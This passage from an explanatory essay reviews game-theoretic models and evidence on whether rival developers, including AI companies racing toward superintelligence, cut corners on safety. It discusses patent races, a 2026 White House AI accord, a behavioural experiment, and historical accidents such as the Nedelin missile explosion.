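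The laggards that caught up also had a backer who was willing to keep paying before the effort succeeded. Stalin funded the Soviet atomic bomb, Congress funded the Moon landing, and Samsung's other businesses funded its memory chips. Soviet computing shows that money alone was not enough. The effort also had to reach the factories, where that programme was weakest. The people in charge had to agree on what to build too, but the designers of the Soviet Moon rocket disagreed.

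Being late did less harm when coming second was still valuable, as it was with the atomic bomb but not with the Moon landing. The second company to make a memory chip can still sell it and use the income to develop the next generation.

Of the conditions for catching up, a laggard has the least control over how the leader reacts. Intel gave up on memory chips, Motorola stayed with analogue phones, and the Soviet Union waited three years before trying to land on the Moon. Germany, by contrast, picked a naval contest that Britain considered vital and could afford to win.

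## Why would rivals who all fear a disaster still cut corners on safety?

When a laggard gets close, the leader can speed up by spending less effort on safety, and the laggard can do the same. Both sides may cut corners even if the technology could cause a disaster that would ruin them both, because a side that is careful while its rival is careless may lose the race and still suffer the disaster. Game theorists have modeled this problem with sides that are rational and know the danger.

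### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In the simplest models, each side either races or holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Both sides holding back and both sides racing are therefore stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

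*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. In its example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A side that thinks the other will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is more than 1/9.

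Winning alone is worth so little in this example because Katzke and Futerman borrow an assumption from people who favour racing, namely that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any army. If so, rivals might start a war to stop the project. Losing control of such a system would be catastrophic, and even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

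This makes the race a trust dilemma only if disaster is likely enough. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, winning safely is worth 15, and both losing and disaster are worth 0. If racing leads to disaster with probability d, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 15(1 − d). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this is more than 10, which happens when d is below one third, and a trust dilemma if d is above one third.

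But racing is still the better response to a rival that races, because a risky chance to win is worth more than certain defeat. If two racing sides are equally likely to win, each side's expected value is 7.5(1 − d). At d = 0.5, a side should hold back only if it is at least 60% sure that the other will. At d = 0.9, it needs to be only about 8% sure. Greater danger makes restraint easier to agree on but does not end a race that has already started.

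Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that fears disaster and races anyway. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It will choose the 10% risk, though an agreement that stopped both countries would be better for it than either option.

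Some company leaders talk as if they were in a trust dilemma. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. But according to Lawfare, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that speed wins in military AI and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. Someone who believes this will race, either because they think the danger is small or because they think their rival is certain to race.

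Such beliefs can cause a race even if they are wrong. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could start the race its leaders fear by rushing to build superintelligence itself.

### How far a leader lowers its safety

Real developers also choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of this choice that many later models extend. Each side has a capability c and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety slows it down, and the side with the higher score wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

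A side gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins and the rival's technology works, the losing side gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a side does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two sides, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can accept defeat and expect (1 − e)s. Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is then also its expected payoff. Undercutting the leader pays if

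s − D > (1 − e)s, which means s > D/e

The leader therefore lowers its safety to D/e, the level where the laggard gains nothing by undercutting it. If D is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe.

With e = 0.9 and a lead of D = 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.33. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to 0.03, but its expected payoff would then be 0.03, the same as from accepting defeat. Doubling the lead to D = 0.6 raises the leader's safety to 0.67, which halves the risk of disaster from 67% to 33%. If the two sides are level, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain.

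Both sides end up worse off than if they had been careful. With D = 0.3, the leader gets 0.33 and the laggard 0.03, whereas they would get 1 and 0.1 if both were completely safe. But the leader can't choose to be completely safe on its own, because the laggard would then win with a safety of just under 0.7, and the leader would get only about 0.07.

Reducing enmity helps as much as increasing the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that firms could do this by promising to give away part of the prize. Suppose e = 0.9 and the winner must give half the prize to causes that both firms value 80% as much as keeping the same amount themselves. The winner then values the outcome at 0.9 and the loser values it at 0.45, so losing is half as good as winning instead of almost worthless. The effective enmity falls to 0.5, and with D = 0.3 the leader's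 safety rises from 0.33 to 0.6. The firms would have to believe the promise, though, and a winner that became extremely powerful might break it.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. The table shows results from their formulas for sides with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each side knows | Risk of disaster, two sides | Risk of disaster, five sides |
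|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In a race between two sides, a side that doesn't know how capable either one is has an even chance of winning without cutting safety, so a cut would often endanger a victory it would have had anyway. A side that knows it is weak has less to lose and takes more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever a rival is close behind. But if enmity and capabilities are both low, public information can be safer than each side knowing only its own capability.

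### Luck in winning

In Armstrong's model the side with the higher score always wins, which is why two level rivals abandon safety altogether. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If the two sides' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. Decisiveness, m, is how likely a small lead in performance is to win the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a side a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach Armstrong's.

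More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are generally more dangerous. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners on safety adds little to a side's chance of winning, so neither side has much reason to do it.

Decisiveness also determines whether knowing a rival's position raises or lowers the risk. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. In the worked example by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When luck plays a larger part in the race, even close rivals have less reason to take risks, so the reduction in competition from a known gap matters more.

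The model also covers races in which both sides test the technology and either could cause the disaster. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because its own care is only part of what prevents a disaster. If both sides' tests matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or the other's capability, they choose 45% less safety than if only the winner's tests mattered. The exception is when luck is so important that they had safety to spare.

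### Do four historical races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate how information and the size of the gap affect risk.

| What the sides knew | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | Low risk: South African nuclear programme | High risk: ICBM race |
| Capabilities public | High risk: space race | Low risk: Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

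The model describes behaviour in the space race fairly well. The first Soviet satellite showed everyone what the Soviet Union could do, and the American government then hurried its own satellite programme. But a failed launch, such as the American one in December 1957, did not threaten both countries, so the space race lacked the shared disaster that the model is about.

The ICBM race fits the model in one respect. American officials wrongly believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly, as the model predicts for a side that thinks it is weak. However, the race was mostly over the number of missiles, while the model describes a race over quality. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer no evidence that the United States made its missiles less safe to build them sooner.

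Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil have chosen not to build a bomb, although they had the technical ability. In the model, such countries hold back because they know they are too far behind to win. But they have sufficient reasons to hold back even without a race, because the treaty offers its members civilian nuclear technology and a country that started a weapons programme would risk punishment.

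South Africa fits worst. It worked on nuclear weapons secretly from 1971 and had six by 1990, and no rival sped up in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe its first weapon, from 1979, as thermonuclear, but South Africa's weapons were fission bombs, which the United States had built 34 years earlier. The secrecy may well have kept its neighbours from reacting, but none of them was in a close race with it.

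The four cases show that information about a rival can make a government hurry or hold back, but Emery-Xu and colleagues did not measure how much safety anyone gave up.

### When can rivals stop?

In Armstrong's model, each side chooses once and cannot react to the other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that watch each other over time. Each firm advances its technology until it stops for good. The monthly risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on whichever firm's technology is more advanced, and the danger is over once both have stopped.

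A firm's incentive to continue depends on how much another month of development would raise its profits if its rival stood still. If the gain is 2%, the race ends by the time the risk of disaster reaches 2% a month. Each firm sees immediately what the other does, so a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will stop too, because the extra profit no longer justifies the risk.

If firms find out too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If they find out faster, they do stop, but each prefers to stop second, so they may go past the point where they would have stopped with perfect observation. The expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay in detection.

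Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did. The firms race until disaster strikes if trust is low, and may either stop at once or race to disaster if it is moderate. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

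This is compatible with Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, because the two models are about different information. In Armstrong's model, each side learns how capible its rival is, and therefore how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm learns whether its rival has stopped, which lets it stop too. An agreement to slow down requires knowing whether rivals have stopped, but in practice inspectors may not be able to find that out without revealing something about how capable they are.

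*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading AI gets ahead of it. The firms can race at full speed or advance no faster than safety research does.

Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed. Pacing themselves to match it would lower their profit growth by 10 percentage points a year. Both firms are better off pacing if the danger from racing is equivalent to a constant risk of disaster of more than 10% a year.

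Firms do not always slow down, or "pace", even when both would be better off doing so. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants. When the hazard is high enough, pacing is the only equilibrium, because each firm would slow down to protect its own future profits. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have developed, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

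A very dangerous technology may be easier to restrain than a moderately dangerous one, provided that firms recognise the danger. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits firms would lose. Pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, but firms that underestimated the hazard would race when they should not.

### How much faster do rivals go?

Gan (2026) tries to quantify the problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. A catastrophe at any of them would wipe out all three.

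Slowing down helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. Each extra month of safety research before a given stage lowers the hazard at that stage by about 8%. A company decides whether one more month of delay is worthwhile by comparing the reduction in hazard with what it would lose. The smallest reduction that justifies a month's delay is

for a racing company: Nr + κ(N − 1)π

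under a common rule: r

Here N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate, which is how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. κ measures how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is Nr because a company with N − 1 rivals counts only one Nth of the danger it adds. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing company will wait a month only if doing so reduces the danger by about 8.3%. Under a rule that maximised the three companies' joint payoff, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough.

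| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ so that the model would produce that share. The rate at which safety knowledge reduces danger comes from the same group's judgement that strict safety rules could cut the 75% risk to about 40%. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would not reduce the risk, and even a common rule would not slow the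 companies down.

The 69-month figure also depends on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. Computing power would grow almost 3,000-fold in that time, so the companies could finish while using only 0.06% of it for capability research. Investors might not pay for such growth if progress were that slow.

When Gan lowers the starting risk of catastrophe from racing to 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, so racing still looks much worse. But if the starting risk is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies race in the way Gan assumes, so the direction of the result is more believable than the numbers.

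Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies cuts capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord calls for each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is not legally enforceable but leaves open the possibility of later laws, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but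 did not sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also suggested a committee could oversee the industry, but The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that it was unclear who would sit on it or whether its decisions would have any force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

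The accord sets no limit on speed. Earlier that month Amodei had called for pacing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to back work on the tools that pacing would require.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from arriving early. The accord could reduce the risk by making companies do more safety research, but they would use some of the extra safety to go faster. If every company raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing companies would increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule, the risk would be 4% with the same amount of safety research.

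This conclusion follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions that companies choose their speed freely and that audits can affect only safety. The model leaves out the possibility that an auditor might find a dangerous flaw and a board might delay a product because of it. But the accord does not require companies to publish the audits, so it gives rivals little of the information about each other's behaviour that they would need to slow down together.

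### Scharre's security dilemma over safety

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that rivals can become less careful without being in an arms race. Each government fears that the other will deploy military AI first, so each may shorten its tests, and both end up with less reliable systems. This security dilemma over safety can arise even if neither side's military budget is growing unusually fast. A slow military bureaucracy does not prevent it, since a programme can take decades and still rush its testing.

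Scharre sees a similar danger in how fast wars are fought. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals let machines make decisions faster than people can, even if the decisions were bad. Automated trading has created the same pressure for speed in financial markets, where prices have sometimes crashed within minutes. Regulators can halt trading for everyone in a market, but no regulator can make states pause.

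Scharre also gives a reason to doubt the models' basic assumption that safety only slows a side down. Armed forces want weapons that work and obey orders, and thorough testing helps with both. If safety slowed a side half as much as Armstrong assumes, a leader with D = 0.3 and e = 0.9 could choose a safety of 0.67 instead of 0.33. If careful work improved the technology enough, there would be no trade-off. Nobody has measured how safety work affects the speed of AI development, and the effect probably differs between a chatbot that customers will abandon if it fails and a secret research system.

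The models also assume values for enmity and decisiveness, which none of these papers measures in a real race. They assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally, which may be true of losing control of a superintelligence but not of a weapon that kills its own crew. If a disaster ruined only the side that caused it, the side behind would have less reason to take more risks than a careless leader, since it could wait for the leader to fail.

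Most important, the sides in these models know how safety or speed affects the risk. Scharre points out that nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology in advance, and that organisations under pressure can convince themselves it is low. A government might therefore cut corners without deciding that winning was worth a large risk of disaster.

Scharre proposes that governments test their own systems properly, tell rivals that they are doing so, and spend visibly on safety research. He also wants officials to stop talking about an "AI arms race", because such talk encourages others to hurry. He accepts that Russia and China might not respond in good faith. These steps could work in a trust dilemma, where each side wants to hold back and needs only some confidence that the other will too. They would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a side sure of its rival's restraint would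 still do better by racing.

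## Does a side that is behind give up or take more risks?

A side that is far behind often does best to give up, while one that could still overtake the leader may try harder or take more risks. Economists worked out much of this by studying patent races, in which firms spend money on research and the first to make an invention gets most of the reward. The choice matters to more people when a risk could lead to disaster for everyone, and a hostile side that is behind may take such a risk because it feels it has little to lose.

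### How a small lead can end a race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can make a rival quit at once. In their basic model, a firm's chance of making the invention grows with its experience, and all firms gain experience at the same rate. One firm could profit alone, but two firms that both raced to the end would expect to lose money.

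Suppose staying in the race against a rival becomes worthwhile after three years of experience. A firm that started a month early reaches that point a month early and will not quit after that. Its rival would then lose money by continuing. Both firms can foresee this, so the rival drops out at the start, even if it would have been almost as likely as the leader to invent first.

The argument fails if the rival can get ahead. If the research has several stages, the rival might get lucky and finish an early one first. It might also get ahead by speeding up its work in secret, if firms find out only later what their competitors have been doing.

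In a version of the model with such a delay, a firm can take one step per period, or two at more than twice the cost. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. The leader is one step from the finish and the laggard is two. If the leader takes one step and the laggard takes two, they tie, and each has an even chance of getting the patent. In equilibrium, the laggard quits 76% of the time and otherwise takes two steps, while the leader takes two steps 60% of the time. A firm two or more steps behind always quits, because even taking two steps would leave it at least one step behind, where its expected gain is zero.

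Nikon and Canon's withdrawal from EUV lithography looks somewhat like a side giving up when it was behind. Germany kept building battleships while it was well behind Britain, but in that race coming second still had some value.

### Who tries harder?

Even if neither side quits, each must decide how hard to try. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows.

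Suppose two firms each need three more breakthroughs to win and are equally likely to make each one. Whichever makes the next one will have a 69% chance of winning, and the other will have 31%, a difference of about 38 percentage points. If one firm needs four breakthroughs and the other needs only one, each firm's chance of winning differs by just 12.5 points depending on who makes the next breakthrough, so both have less reason to work for it. The leader still has an extra reason to try, because getting further ahead discourages its rival and makes the rest of the race cheaper.

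A leader that already sells a successful product may instead put less effort into research. Suppose it earns 60 a year, and a new product would take over the whole market and earn 100. A challenger that invented the product would gain 100 a year, but the leader would gain only 40. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) concluded that when the outcome of research is uncertain, the established firm invests less than the challenger and is less likely to get the patent.

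The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery had reached the opposite conclusion in 1982. In their model, the firm that spends more always invents first, so the leader must outspend the challenger to avoid competition. Suppose the leader earns 100 a year alone, but competition would leave it with 20 and the challenger with 50. Keeping the market is then worth 80 a year to the leader, and entering it is worth 50 to the challenger, so the leader has more reason to spend. When research is uncertain, the leader can hope that its old product will keep earning money for years.

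### What disk-drive makers did

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) tested these theories on computer disk drive makers. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's theory predicts. Lerner accounted for differences in technological opportunity, shortages of finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry. Accounting for exits matters because firms that gave up would otherwise vanish from the data, leaving only those that had kept trying.

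The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and when many new firms were entering the industry. Individual rivals probably mattered less in those cases, so the weaker pattern is some evidence that trailing firms were responding to the leader.

Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues (1998) also studied disk drives, measuring how much data each firm could fit on a given area of disk. The leader in one year was less likely to innovate the next year than the firms just behind it. Firms further back did not disappear as quickly as they would in a winner-take-all race. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites two more studies, from 1995 and 2004, in which lagging firms tried to catch up.

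Disk drives were a fairly favourable case for trailing firms, though. A company with the second-best drive could still sell it, and could see from the leader's product what was possible. Some of what counted as innovation by these firms may have been easier than the leader's, since they could improve their drives a good deal just by doing what the leader had already done.

### Long shots

The side that is behind can also take more risks than its rival. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a contest in which each side can advance steadily or make a risky move, and at any given moment only the side in front can win.

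A risky move can give the laggard a chance of getting in front, even if it gains less on average than steady work. Suppose the laggard is three steps behind and steady work moves each side forward one step a month. If both work steadily, the laggard will still be three steps behind when the leader wins. If the laggard instead spends a month on a move with a 10% chance of gaining five steps and a 90% chance of gaining none, it gains only half a step on average, but a success would put it ahead.

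Liu finds that a laggard still in the contest always takes the risky move, however poor its average result. The laggard quits once the gap is too large, but it holds on longer if the prize is bigger or staying in costs less. If the risky move is slightly better on average than steady work, the leader also takes it when the laggard is close to quitting, because a slightly larger lead would make the laggard quit.

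In Andrews's *Two Ways to the Top* (2016), a firm does ordinary research when it is close behind and switches to long shots when it is far behind. Ordinary research in this model costs more the further behind a firm falls, while the cost of a long shot stays the same. A firm that is far behind may therefore quit or try a long shot, depending on whether it can still afford one large enough to help.

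### When a gamble endangers everyone

A failed gamble in a patent race mostly hurts the firm that made it, but a dangerous technology can also hurt others. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies countries that can deploy such a technology early or wait until they have learned to make it safer. The country that is behind cuts corners to try to win if the two sides are very hostile and it is fairly close to the leader. If it is not very capable, or the two sides are only moderately hostile, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

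A simplified calculation shows why, using the payoffs from Armstrong's model (1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's safe win, where e is enmity). Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys early, there is a disaster with probability d, and if there is no disaster it wins with probability w. The gamble is then worth (1 − d)(1 − e + ew), and it is better than waiting if

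w > d(1 − e) / ((1 − d)e)

Suppose the risk of disaster is 30%. At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard should gamble if doing so gives it more than about a 5% chance of winning. At 0.5, it needs a chance of more than 43%. At 0.3, gambling would be no better than waiting even if victory were certain.

Catching up can make a hostile laggard more careful. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and gambling adds 20 percentage points to a side's chance of winning. For a laggard that would otherwise certainly lose, gambling is worth about 0.20 and being careful is worth 0.10, so it gambles. Once it is level, it has a 50% chance of winning without gambling and a 70% chance with it. Being careful is then worth 0.55 and gambling 0.51, so it is careful.

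The shared risk therefore falls when the side catching up is capable and hostile, but rises when that side is weak or only mildly hostile, because a side that had been staying out may now deploy the technology. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, narrowing the gap between two sides never makes the race safer if each knows the other's capability.

If Stafford and colleagues are right, slowing down a rival is not always safe. A hostile rival held just close enough to catch up may have a stronger reason to gamble than one left alone or pushed much further behind. It would be hard for a government to know which of these positions its policy had put the rival in, because it cannot measure the rival's enmity and may misjudge its capability.

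Their model also implies that making a technology safer can increase the danger. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and gambling gives the laggard a 20% chance of winning. If the risk of disaster is 30%, the gamble is worth 0.42 and waiting is worth 0.50, so the laggard waits. If research halves the risk to 15%, the gamble is worth 0.51, so the laggard deploys the technology and the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 15%. Halving the risk again would reduce the danger, because the laggard would already be using the technology.

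### Testing the idea on people

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model developers who imitate whichever strategies have earned the most. Some developers always follow safety rules, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one, but loses everything with probability p.

When a large prize is close, other earnings hardly matter. If everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Everyone is therefore better off being safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

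p > 1 − 1/s

But an unsafe developer racing against a safe one takes the whole prize, while two developers of the same kind share it. Safety tends to spread only if it earns more than recklessness against an even mix of the two, which requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe. Han and colleagues think regulation is useful in that range but could do harm below it, where the gain in speed is worth the risk. When the prize is far off, speed matters less and safe developers usually do better.

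Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a race of this kind into an online game. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

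The player who got furthest won 100 points, or 50 for a tie. Anyone who won or tied could then lose all their earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but there was no difference. They also expected unsafe choices to depend on people's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, but found no significant link.

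The game's design may partly explain why the higher maximum risk made no difference. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays safely, a player who makes a single unsafe move wins the whole prize instead of half of it. That move raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 103 if the maximum risk is 60%, and to about 99 if it is 90%. The higher maximum penalized players who always played unsafely but did little to discourage a single unsafe move.

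The 10% group was added later. It differed significantly from both other groups, apparently because people in it chose the unsafe option more often, although one caption in the paper describes the opposite.

The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. In more detailed versions, the same comparison gave odds 1.8 to 1.9 times as high among people who had just played safely themselves. But in the preregistered type of analysis, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

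The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This difference was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

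The experiment therefore supports the claim that recklessness spreads between rivals more strongly than the claim that falling behind causes recklessness. It also cannot test the prediction about shared danger in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, because a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader might be able to persuade a laggard not to race. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries.

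Paying the laggard to stop racing might not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. A leader that promised yearly payments could stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and the laggard would expect this. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

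When the rewards for winning are high, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is very far behind poses so little threat that the leader has no reason to give anything away. A laggard that is nearly level would give up a good chance of winning by accepting the deal, and the leader may have few discoveries that the laggard lacks.

The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons. Most scholars and policymakers want some such system, according to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, but they disagree about whether the existing one has done more harm than good. One worry is that civilian help has brought some countries closer to a bomb. This problem would be worse for a technology whose useful and dangerous forms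 depend on mostly the same knowledge, because whatever the leader shared would also help the laggard build the dangerous form.

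## Have real races made technology less safe?

Rivalry has led governments and companies to rush projects that then killed people. It is harder to show that races make technology less safe overall, because the best-known accidents had other causes too, and some fiercely competitive industries have become much safer.

The table lists seven accidents that people have blamed at least partly on competition.

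| Accident | Deaths | Position of the side that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Windscale reactor fire, Britain, 1957 | None at once, perhaps 100 or more from cancer | Behind both superpowers |
| R-16 missile explosion, Soviet Union, 1960 | About 92 | Behind in usable long-range missiles |
| Submarine K-19, Soviet Union, 1961 | 8 within weeks | Behind in missile submarines |
| Apollo 1 fire, United States, January 1967 | 3 | Level or ahead |
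| Soyuz 1 crash, Soviet Union, April 1967 | 1 | Behind |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, Soviet Union, 1979 | At least 66 | Ahead, since the United States had stopped |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | Behind Airbus in fuel-efficient engines |

### The Nedelin explosion

The R-16 was a Soviet intercontinental missile meant to counter the American Atlas. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) recounts that work was ahead of schedule for a first launch in July 1961. Then Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, decided to launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the revolution.

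RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* uses eyewitness accounts and once-secret documents to reconstruct what followed. Technicians fuelled the rocket on 23 October and found a leak, which their managers accepted. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong seals, so the rocket could stay fuelled for only two more days. The head of the test range later said his team had proposed draining the rocket and been refused. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* says Nedelin himself refused.

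The next day about 250 people were working around the fuelled rocket, and Nedelin sat within 20 metres of it. To save time, technicians ran several tests at once, and they left a start-up switch for the rocket's systems in the wrong position. When someone reset it, the second-stage engine fired into the fuel tank below. The explosion killed 74 people on the pad, 16 more died of their injuries, and searchers later found two more bodies.

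The pressure to hurry is well documented. Witnesses remembered the Kremlin calling at least twice that day to ask when the missile would fly, though it is uncertain whether Khrushchev made the calls. The investigating commission blamed a design flaw in the control system and overconfident managers. A slower schedule would have left more time to find the flaw, and clearing the pad would have saved most of the victims.

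The commission still wanted tests to resume in November. The R-16 lost control on its first flight in February 1961, but that flight came five months before the original launch date, so a government that cared mainly about the schedule had little reason to regret the haste.

### Six other accidents

At Windscale, in north-west England, two reactors made plutonium for British bombs. By 1957 the government also wanted material for a hydrogen bomb. It hoped to have the bomb before a test ban could stop it and in time to persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again, which mattered at least as much as beating a rival. Staff trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel containers to raise output, which reduced the safety margin. A fire began during a routine heating of the graphite, a process the operators understood poorly and had too few instruments to monitor.

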